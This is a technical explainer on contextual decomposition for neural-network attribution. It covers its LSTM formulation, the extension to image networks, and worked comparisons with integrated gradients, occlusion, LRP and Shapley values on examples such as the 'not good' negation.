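# Contextual decomposition and hierarchical interaction attributions for neural networks

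## Attribution scores and why single-feature scores miss interactions

Contextual decomposition (CD) explains individual outputs of a neural network. The user picks a group of inputs, such as a phrase in a sentence, and the method splits the network's output into the part due to that group and the rest. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced CD for networks that process text. Later researchers applied it to image networks, to training and to the internal parts of language models.

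CD is an attribution method. An attribution is a score for how much an input feature, a group of features or an internal part of a network contributed to one output. Several attribution methods existed by 2017, but they mostly scored one word or pixel at a time. CD was designed to capture interactions between features, which those scores miss.

### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. A photograph enters it as pixel brightnesses, and a sentence enters as a list of numbers for each word, known as the word's vector. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals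 into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In the notation of Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, slightly adapted, neuron $k$ outputs

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ b_k + \sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)$$

where the $a_j$ are the outputs of the layer below, the $w_{jk}$ are weights and $b_k$ is the bias. These outputs are the network's activations. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −3, and a bias of 0.5, the total is −0.5 and the activation is 0.

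The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities. Training sets the weights and biases by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer image network this way on 1.3 million labelled pictures, which took about 12 days on a single graphics card. After training, the parameters no longer change, so the network is a fixed function.

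Anyone with a neural network's file can read its millions of weights, but the weights alone do not explain why the network made a particular prediction. Attribution explains a single prediction by dividing the output $f(x)$, usually the logit of a chosen class, among the features of the input $x$. A doctor might use this to check that a diagnosis is based on the tissue in the image and not on an artefact of slide preparation.

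A linear model's output is easy to divide among its features. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and Samek and colleagues show that the main attribution methods all return exactly this answer when the baseline is zero. The methods differ only when the function is nonlinear.

### Four ways to score one feature

The cheapest method is gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

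The gradient for feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute it for every feature. A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the entries in its vector. But the slope at one point can be a poor guide to how much a feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit even though it is the only feature and wholly determines the output.

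Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, meant to represent the absence of any signal, to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

On the flat function, with a baseline of 0, this gives the feature a score of 1, as it should. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to approximate the integral. The weakness is that the scores depend on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, whereas a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct, but they measure changes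 from different baselines, so a user who forgets which baseline the software used won't know what the scores mean.

Occlusion, which is called leave one out when the features are words, removes a feature and records the change:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and watched how the classifier's output changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face but not the ball changed the predicted label to "tennis ball". In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a review with a strongly positive label.

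Occlusion tests each feature only with all the others in place, so it underestimates the importance of redundant features. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes an output that reaches its maximum once $i_1 + i_2$ reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to zero.

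Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the whole output as the "relevance" of the top neuron and hand it down layer by layer, in proportion to what each lower neuron fed in:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

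The total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that this conservation requirement does not determine a unique answer or guarantee a meaningful one, and many variants of the rule exist.

A related complaint is that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

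Sarpong and Commey, however, list LRP as independent of the implementation under its standard rules. The disagreement seems to arise from how the biases are treated. If biases receive no relevance, as in the formula above, then at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other. If each bias is included in the denominator and keeps its share of the relevance, both networks give 3 and −1. But then LRP on a ReLU network equals gradient times input (an equivalence that Shrikumar and colleagues also report, up to a scaling factor), so it also misses the effects of features where the output is flat.

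Speed also matters when someone wants thousands of explanations. On VGG-16, a standard image network, Samek and colleagues produced about 204 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

### The "not good" example

All four methods return one number per feature. A two-word review is enough to see what goes missing. Suppose a sentiment network gives a positive logit to praise and a negative one to criticism, with the values below. (The numbers are invented for illustration, as is the arithmetic that follows from them; no trained model produced them.)

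| Words present | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

Write $v(S)$ for the logit when only the words in the group $S$ are present. Since the empty input gives 0, $v(S)$ can serve as the score of the feature group $S$. The interaction is the amount by which a group's score differs from the sum of its parts' separate scores:

$$v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good}) = -1.5 + 0.5 - 2 = -3$$

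That −3 is the negation. "Not" is faintly negative by itself and "good" is clearly positive, and only the combination turns praise into criticism.

A network needs very little machinery for this. Let $n$ and $g$ be 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise. Three hidden neurons reproduce the whole table:

$$f = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n + g - 1)$$

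The third neuron stays at zero unless both words are there.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the best-known way of dividing such a total fairly. It is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. If "not" comes first it moves the logit from 0 to −0.5; if it comes second it moves the logit from 2 to −1.5, a change of −3.5. The average is −2. "Good" contributes 2 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. For $d$ features forming the set $N$, the general formula is

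$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among explanations that consist of a constant plus one score per feature present, only the Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Computing the values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice people estimate the values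 by sampling.

Here is what each method makes of "not good" when applied to the three-neuron network, with the empty input as the baseline:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.5 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Occlusion | −3.5 | −1 | −4.5 |
| LRP, biases keep a share | −3.5 | −1 | −4.5 |
| LRP, biases get no share | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
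| Shapley value | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The four methods give only two distinct sets of scores. Gradient times input and occlusion assign the full −3 interaction to each word, so they count it twice and their sums fall below the true total of −1.5. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value assign half of it to each word, so their scores sum correctly. But no row contains either the 2 that "good" contributes on its own or the −3.

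Scores with the correct sum can still miss interactions. Consider a second network with no interaction, in which "not" is always worth −2 and "good" is always worth 0.5. Its Shapley values are also −2 and 0.5. A reader who has only those two scores cannot tell a network that has learned negation from one that only adds up word values, even though the two would give very different outputs for the one-word review "good".

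Single-feature scores are correct answers to the question of how to divide a total among features, and the −1 that occlusion gives "good" correctly describes what happens when "good" joins "not". But a joint effect doesn't naturally belong to any one feature. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits everything to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other", and end their paper by acknowledging that they have not addressed interactions between features.

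The same thing happens with real reviews. Murdoch and colleagues looked at the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a review from the Yelp website. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, in the 93rd percentile of the weights in a simple linear sentiment model, yet the four earlier methods they tried on their own network scored it as neutral or highly negative. The context had leaked into the word's score, much as "not" drags "good" down from 2 to 0.5 or −1. (CD, they report, scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative.)

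### Scoring a group and choosing which groups to show

If an effect belongs to a group of words, the group itself needs a score. One option is to add up the word scores, as Murdoch and colleagues did to get phrase scores from the older methods. This works for the whole input when the method is complete, but for a phrase inside a longer sentence, the sum also includes parts of the phrase's interactions with the words around it. Deleting the phrase has the same redundancy problem as occluding single words. Running the network on the phrase alone avoids both problems, but the input is then mostly blank and unlike the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such inputs produce artefacts. The choice matters even for the one-word group "good", which scores 2 by isolation and −1 by deletion. Later work needed a way to keep the whole sentence in place and still separate the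 phrase's own contribution from that of its surroundings.

The number of possible groups is also a problem. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, 210 unbroken phrases (counting single words and the full sentence) and 1,048,575 possible groups if the words need not be adjacent. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ subsets of pixels. Game theory offers interaction scores for pairs and larger sets, but Samek and colleagues judge the Shapley version infeasible to compute exactly for most deep networks. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could read a million scores for one sentence, so a useful method also has to pick out the few groups worth showing.

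## Decomposing the output of an LSTM, 2017–2018

The first version of CD works only on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a standard choice for text in 2017. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and repeatedly multiplies signals from different words. CD sorts the resulting products into those that come only from the chosen phrase and those that involve other words.

### How an LSTM reads a sentence

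An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from word to word: a cell state $c_t$, which acts as its memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which feeds into the next step. Both start at zero. When word number $t$ arrives as a vector $x_t$, the network computes

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
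g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot i_t \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}$$

The $W$s and $V$s are weight matrices and the $b$s are biases. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The fifth line updates the cell's memory. The forget gate $f_t$ scales down the old memory, so an entry of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of the old value. Then the network adds new content $g_t$, scaled by the input gate $i_t$. The output gate $o_t$ scales what leaves the cell. After the last word, number $T$, a final matrix $W$ turns $h_T$ into $Wh_T$, which has one logit per class.

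### The 2017 sum over words

CD grew out of an earlier method that scored single words. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, found a way to write an LSTM's logit as a sum with one term per word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, restate it in terms of a "net load". If $w$ is the row of $W$ for the class in question, the net load after word $j$ is

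$$n_j = w \cdot \big(o_T \odot \tanh(f_{j+1} \odot \dots \odot f_T \odot c_j)\big)$$

This takes the memory as it stood after word $j$, fades it through all the later forget gates, and converts what survives into a logit. The score of word $j$ is the gain, $s_j = n_j - n_{j-1}$. Since $n_0$ is zero and $n_T$ is the full logit, the scores add up to the logit exactly. The method's name is cell decomposition. (A simpler version in the same paper leaves out the later forget gates, and Murdoch and Szlam found its scores much noisier.)

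To check that the scores were meaningful, they searched for phrases that consistently scored high for one class and built a crude classifier from them, which goes down a ranked list of the phrases and returns the class of the first one that appears in the text. On Yelp reviews this list reached 86.5% accuracy, against 95.3% for the LSTM itself and 65.0% for a list built from gradient scores. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews with sentiment labels for every phrase and every review, the list reached 76.2%, the LSTM 87.3% and the gradient list 68.0%. The simpler version did slightly better there, at 77.4%. On a set of questions about films, the list found the right answer 74.3% of the time and the LSTM 80.1%. The word scores therefore capture much of what the LSTM learned, at least for these tasks.

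But cell decomposition doesn't score a phrase separately from its words. Murdoch and Szlam express each word's contribution as a factor, $e^{s_j}$, and multiply the factors of the words in a phrase, which amounts to adding the scores $s_j$. A phrase's score therefore equals the sum of its words' scores, and the interaction is zero by construction. Any joint effect is included in the score of whichever word comes later. With the invented logits given earlier for "not good", the running total goes from 0 to −0.5 to −1.5, so "not" would get −0.5 and "good" −1. If the words came in the opposite order and the logits stayed the same, "good" would get 2 and "not" −3.5.

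The phrase list failed, predictably, where context changed a phrase's sentiment. It labelled one review positive because of the phrase "witty dialogue", though the reviewer was complaining about how a film treated the witty dialogue of a classic. It labelled another negative because of the word "mess", in a sentence that called the film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The LSTM classified both correctly. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, gives this kind of gap as the motive for CD, since an LSTM goes beyond a linear model by learning interactions.

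### Splitting every state in two

CD starts from a phrase that the user picks, say words $q$ to $r$ of the sentence. It writes both of the LSTM's states as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The relevant part $\beta$ holds what comes from the phrase alone, and the remainder $\gamma$ holds everything else, including what the phrase and its surroundings produce jointly. All four terms start at zero, and the method then computes the split at step $t$ from the split at step $t-1$.

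Some of this is easy. The total that enters the input gate, for example, is

$$W_i x_t + V_i\beta_{t-1} + V_i\gamma_{t-1} + b_i$$

and each piece has an obvious owner. The second belongs to the phrase and the third to the remainder. The first belongs to the phrase if word $t$ lies inside it, and otherwise to the remainder. The bias is a constant that belongs to neither, so CD keeps it separate for now.

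The total then goes through a sigmoid, and the sigmoid of a sum does not equal the sum of the sigmoids. So Murdoch and colleagues needed a way to write the gate's value as a sum of contributions, one for each term in the total.

### Turning a curve into a sum of shares

Take tanh, with two inputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. One could add them in order and record how far each one moves the output, as cell decomposition does with words. Words come in a natural order, though, and the pieces inside a gate do not. Murdoch and colleagues therefore average over all orderings. For two inputs, the share of the first is

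$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

Suppose the inputs are 1 and −2. If the 1 comes first, it moves the output from 0 to tanh(1) = 0.762. If it comes second, it moves the output from tanh(−2) = −0.964 to tanh(−1) = −0.762, a gain of 0.202, because the curve is flatter between −2 and −1 than between 0 and 1. Its share is the average of the two gains, 0.482. The −2 moves the output by −0.964 when it comes first and by −1.523 when it comes second, so its share is −1.244. The two shares add up to −0.762, which is tanh(−1), the output for both inputs together.

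The second share is below −1, which is outside the range of tanh. The share of the input 1 also depends on the other input, and would have been 0.762 if the second input had been 0. So even at this first step, a phrase's share depends on the surrounding inputs.

This average is again the Shapley value, applied to the inputs of one activation function instead of the words of a sentence. Computing it exactly takes little computation because a gate has at most four inputs, and so at most 24 orderings. The 2018 paper calls this step "linearizing". Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, avoid the word because each input's share is still a nonlinear function of the inputs.

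When one of the inputs is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues used only the orderings in which the bias comes first, because this improved their results. The sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so shares that start from zero input add up to the gate's value minus ½. Murdoch's own code corrects for this by giving the bias the whole of $\sigma(b)$ and splitting only the rest, so the shares add up to the gate's value exactly. A copy of this code appears in INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a repository from a research group at the University of Southern California. The code also merges the current word with the phrase or the remainder before computing any shares, so each gate has three inputs instead of the paper's four. The totals agree, but the individual shares can differ slightly.

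### Which products belong to the phrase

Each gate is now a sum of three shares. Write $i^\beta$ for the share of the input gate that comes from the phrase (including the current word, if it is in the phrase), $i^\gamma$ for the share that comes from the remainder, and $i^b$ for the share of the bias, and do the same for $f$ and $g$. The new content becomes a product of two sums:

$$i_t \odot g_t = (i^\beta + i^\gamma + i^b) \odot (g^\beta + g^\gamma + g^b)$$

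Multiplying it out gives nine products. The old memory, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, gives six more, since the forget gate has three shares and the cell state has two. Jumelet and colleagues count the same 15, of which CD credits five to the phrase:

$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

The other ten products make up $\gamma^c_t$. A product belongs to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one does and the other is a bias. All other products go to the remainder, including the product of two biases. Putting the bias product there keeps $\beta$ at exactly zero until the phrase begins. Otherwise, a phrase at the end of a sentence would receive credit at every word before it.

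A small example with invented numbers shows the bookkeeping. The network has read "not" and now reads "good", and "good" is the chosen phrase. In one entry of $g_t$, "good" contributes 1, "not" contributes −2 and the bias is zero, so the shares are the 0.48 and −1.24 worked out above. In the same entry of the input gate, each word contributes 1 and the bias is −1. The bias then gets $\sigma(-1)$ = 0.27 and each word gets 0.23. The products are:

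| | "good" in $g$ (0.48) | "not" in $g$ (−1.24) |
|---|---|---|
| **"good" in $i$ (0.23)** | 0.11, to the phrase | −0.29 |
| **"not" in $i$ (0.23)** | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| **bias in $i$ (0.27)** | 0.13, to the phrase | −0.33 |

CD assigns 0.24 to the phrase and −0.80 to the remainder. These sum to −0.56, the true value of the new content. The network is adding a negative value to its memory, but CD still assigns "good" a positive contribution.

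One step is left, from the cell state to the hidden state. CD splits the tanh into shares as before but leaves the output gate whole:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

The calculation repeats for each word to the end of the sentence, including the words after the phrase. The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, which has one number per class. The score is in the same units as the logit, so Murdoch and colleagues suggest reading it like a coefficient in a logistic regression. For a two-class sentiment model, they report the difference between the two class scores.

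The method needs no retraining or change to the network, but it needs a separate pass through the sentence for every phrase, so scoring each word of a 40-word review takes 40 passes. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) class it, along with occlusion, as computationally demanding for this reason.

### What is exact and what is a choice

CD decomposes the network's state without approximating the network. For any phrase, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the true state at every word, so $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$ equals the true logit, apart from any output-layer bias.

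Exactness is little evidence that the split is the right one, because many other splits are equally exact. In the "not good" table, two products, 0.11 and −0.29, mix the words. CD assigns both to the remainder. Assigning both to the phrase would cut the score of "good" from 0.24 to under 0.1, and the total would still be −0.56. The averaging over orderings, the position of the bias and the treatment of the output gate are similar choices. Murdoch and colleagues justify the last two on practical grounds, reporting that putting the bias first improved the results and splitting the output gate did not.

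These choices affect what a score means. Jumelet and colleagues point out that fixing the bias in the first position gives it a relatively larger share that no longer depends on the size of the other inputs. The product of two biases can also be assigned either way. The 2018 paper always assigns it to the remainder, whereas the code in the INK Lab repository assigns it to the phrase whenever the current word is inside the phrase. Scores from the two therefore measure slightly different quantities.

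CD's treatment of the forget gate probably matters most in long sentences. After a phrase ends, later words help determine how much of its memory survives, but CD attributes to the phrase only what the bias and the phrase itself would have preserved. Suppose that later words hold the gate at 0.95, that the bias alone would have set it at 0.73, and that the phrase has no effect on the gate. Ten words later, the network still has 60% of the phrase's memory, while CD attributes about 4% to the phrase and puts the difference in the remainder. This is defensible, since the later words did help preserve the memory, but it means that a low score for an early phrase doesn't necessarily show that the network forgot it. Jumelet and colleagues thought that the rule discards relevant information, and their Generalised CD lets the user choose which products count.

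The remainder also affects $\beta$ through two of the choices. The output gate, which multiplies the phrase's score, depends on every word so far, and the shares depend on the other inputs to the curve, as the 1 and −2 example showed. So $\beta$ is not quite what the phrase would contribute by itself, although the 2018 paper describes it as the contribution made "solely by the given phrase".

### Tests on single words and opposing phrases

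The arithmetic alone can't show whether the split is sensible, so the case for CD depends on experiments. Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on SST, which classified 87.2% of reviews correctly, and one on Yelp, which classified 95.4% correctly. They compared CD with gradient times input, leave one out, cell decomposition and integrated gradients. To score a phrase with these other methods, they added up the word scores, except for leave one out, which can delete the whole phrase at once.

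To get integrated gradients to work, the researchers consulted the method's creators, used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores within each review. They also dropped about 6% of the Yelp reviews because numerical problems made their scores unusable.

They first tested the scores for single words. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed coefficient, on the same data and measured how well each method's word scores correlated with those coefficients. They reasoned that an accurate linear model ranks words sensibly, so scores from the LSTM should resemble that ranking. Arras and colleagues object that such a model ignores the word order and context that an LSTM can use.

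For the second test, they took SST reviews containing a phrase whose label was the opposite of the review's, where the phrase made up between one third and two thirds of the text. For example, one reviewer wrote that it's "easy to love Robin Tunney" and then that "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". They expected a good method to score the positive phrases above zero and the negative ones below. They measured the separation between the two sets of scores with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. A value of 0.74 means that at some cut-off, the share of positive phrases scoring above it exceeds the share of negative phrases by 74 percentage points.

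| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

On single words, CD is competitive but not clearly better than the other methods. Its lead over integrated gradients on SST is small, and the older cell decomposition beats it on Yelp. On phrases, CD ranks first, but gradient times input, the worst method in both word tests, surprisingly ranks second. Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases. Cell decomposition tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones, which explains its score of zero.

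The phrase test somewhat favours CD, because a method scores well if it gives a phrase the sentiment it would have if read alone, which is what CD is meant to isolate. Leave one out measures the effect of deleting the phrase from the review, and it could measure that correctly and still score badly. The test does show that CD recovers a phrase's own sentiment more often than the alternatives do when the review as a whole has the opposite sentiment.

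In a third test, Murdoch and colleagues searched Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that were strongly positive or negative but contained a strong subphrase of the opposite kind, such as "used to be my favorite" and "not worth the time". The scores of positive and negative subphrases had nearly identical distributions under the four older methods but clearly separate ones under CD. They show this in plots and give no statistic. They also used a logistic regression over short word sequences to decide which phrases counted as strong, so any doubts about that measure apply here too.

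### The negation test

The remaining experiment is closest to the purpose of CD, because it scores an interaction directly. Using the phrase labels in SST, Murdoch and colleagues collected phrases of fewer than ten words in which a negation such as "not", "never" or "lacks" comes before something with a clear sentiment. Some turn a negative into a positive, like "isn't a bad film", and some do the reverse, like "isn't very interesting". For each one they computed

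$$\text{interaction} = \text{CD}(\text{whole phrase}) - \text{CD}(\text{negated part}) - \text{CD}(\text{negation word})$$

Each of the three scores comes from a separate run over the same text with a different group selected.

In the example with "not" and "good", the interaction comes from the products that mix the two words. As a group on its own, "good" gets 0.24 of the new content. "Not" on its own gets −0.62, the sum of the terms that involve only "not" and the bias (−0.29 and −0.33). When both words are in the group, the pair gets all of the new content, −0.56. The interaction is therefore −0.56 − 0.24 + 0.62 = −0.18, which is the sum of the two mixed products. These products go to the remainder when only one of the words is in the group and to $\beta$ when both are. In a full network, the later nonlinear steps also contribute to the interaction.

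Leave one out was the only older method that could be compared with CD here, since the others add up word scores, which always gives an interaction of zero. With CD, the positive and negative negations formed two distinct groups towards the outer edges of the distribution of interactions for all phrases of fewer than five words, so negation was among the strongest interactions the network had learned. With leave one out, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero, so it missed many negations. The evidence is again a plot without an error rate. But this test is more convincing than the word correlations, because the direction of each negation comes from the SST labels and not from a logistic regression.

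Murdoch and colleagues also tried using the vector $\beta_T$, before $W$ reduces it to a score, to represent a phrase. They averaged these vectors over the training and validation data and looked for nearest neighbours. The interaction in "not bad" was close to those in "never dull" and "never fails", and the one in "not entertaining" was close to those in "not funny" and "not engaging". They call this evidence anecdotal, and the table covers only five examples, but it suggests that the network handles different negations of similar words in similar ways.

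## Extension to image networks and hierarchical explanations, 2018–2019

The original CD rules cover only the gates and memory of an LSTM, and the user has to pick the phrase. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extends the rules to the layers of other common networks, including image networks. It also adds a search procedure, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which chooses groups of inputs and arranges them in a tree.

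### Rules for each kind of layer

The general version treats a network as a chain of layers. At the input, $\beta_0$ holds the chosen features, with zeros everywhere else, and $\gamma_0$ holds the rest. Each kind of layer needs a rule that turns $\beta_{i-1}$ and $\gamma_{i-1}$ into $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ and keeps $\beta_i + \gamma_i$ equal to the layer's true activation. The last layer's $\beta$ gives the chosen features' score for each class.

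A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Convolutional layers, the main component of image networks, do the same but apply one small set of weights at every position in the image. The weights can act on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, so the group sends $u = W\beta_{i-1}$ into the layer and the rest sends $v = W\gamma_{i-1}$. The bias belongs to neither, and CD divides it in proportion to the sizes of $u$ and $v$:

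$$\beta_i = u + \frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|}\, b, \qquad \gamma_i = v + \frac{|v|}{|u| + |v|}\, b$$

This calculation runs separately for every neuron. If the group contributes 2, the rest contributes −6 and the bias is 1, the group gets a quarter of the bias, so $\beta$ is 2.25 and $\gamma$ is −5.25. These add up to the true total of −3.

Max-pooling layers shrink an image by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. CD finds the position with the largest activation when the network processes the whole image, and passes on the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from that position, even if a different position would have had the largest activation with the group alone.

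For the ReLU, the rule is

$$\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

CD assigns the group the output the neuron would produce from the group's part of the input alone, and assigns the rest of the neuron's output to the remainder. One CD score requires about as much computation as one forward pass. The official code on GitHub often works unchanged on standard image networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, though unusual layers may need extra code.

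### Why the first version failed on deep networks

The bias and ReLU rules replaced earlier ones. Murdoch reports in his thesis that the researchers first applied the LSTM rules directly, but that these did not perform well on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) at Ghent University had independently developed much the same method in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*. They left the bias in the remainder and split the ReLU by averaging over orderings, as Murdoch and colleagues had done with tanh. Their max-pooling rule is the same as the one above.

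Contextual decomposition (CD) worked well on the shallow networks that Godin and colleagues studied. These had a single convolutional layer that read a word letter by letter and predicted grammatical features such as number and gender. To check the scores, the researchers added a made-up character to the start of some Spanish words. When the character perfectly predicted whether a word was singular, it got the highest CD score in every singular word they tested. When it carried no information, CD attributed the prediction to other letters. This is a stronger check than comparing scores with a linear model, because the researchers built the right answer into the data.

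Godin and colleagues also used words that linguists had segmented by hand. In "económicas", for example, the "a" marks the feminine and the "s" the plural. Across Finnish, Spanish and Swedish, and for both convolutional networks and LSTMs, the hand-marked letters were among the two highest-scoring unbroken sequences of their length in 76% to 93% of cases. A final "a" usually suggests a feminine word in Spanish, but "gusta" ("likes") is a verb and has no gender. The network classified it correctly, and CD scored the ending as strong evidence for "feminine" and the stem "gust" as evidence against it. They also examined 243 words that end in "a" but aren't feminine. The negative evidence differed between the words the network got right and those it got wrong, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.07).

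Singh and colleagues found that the same rules produced noisy heat maps on a deep ImageNet network, with unrealistically large scores in areas that should not have affected the prediction. Sharing out the bias reduced the noise, and the new ReLU rule removed the extreme values. Neither change had much effect on their smaller networks for film reviews and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

They judged these improvements by looking at heat maps, which is a risky way to choose a rule. Networks sometimes rely on the background of a photograph, so a heat map that looks sensible can still describe the network wrongly. Checking the sum doesn't help choose between the two versions either, because both add up exactly to the logit.

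### One ReLU neuron under four methods

The difference between the ReLU rules is easiest to see in a single neuron. (This example and the analysis of biases after it follow from the rules by arithmetic and do not come from a published paper.) Suppose the chosen group contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and everything else contributes −3. The total input is −1, so the neuron outputs 0.

| Method | Credit to the group | Credit to everything else |
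|---|---|---|
| New CD rule | 2 | −2 |
| Averaging over orderings | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −2 |

Under the new rule, the group's contribution is ReLU(2) = 2. Under the averaging rule, it is 1, the average over two orderings. Adding the group first raises the output from 0 to 2, while adding it second raises the total input from −3 to −1 and leaves the output at 0. The gradient is zero because the neuron's total input is negative. Occlusion also gives the group a score of zero, because deleting it doesn't change the output.

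A score of 2 is reasonable if the user wants to know what the group would have done without its surroundings, which is the usual question about "good" in "not good". But CD sends a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of −2 into the next layer even though the neuron outputs 0. So a high CD score doesn't show that the network's output depended on the group.

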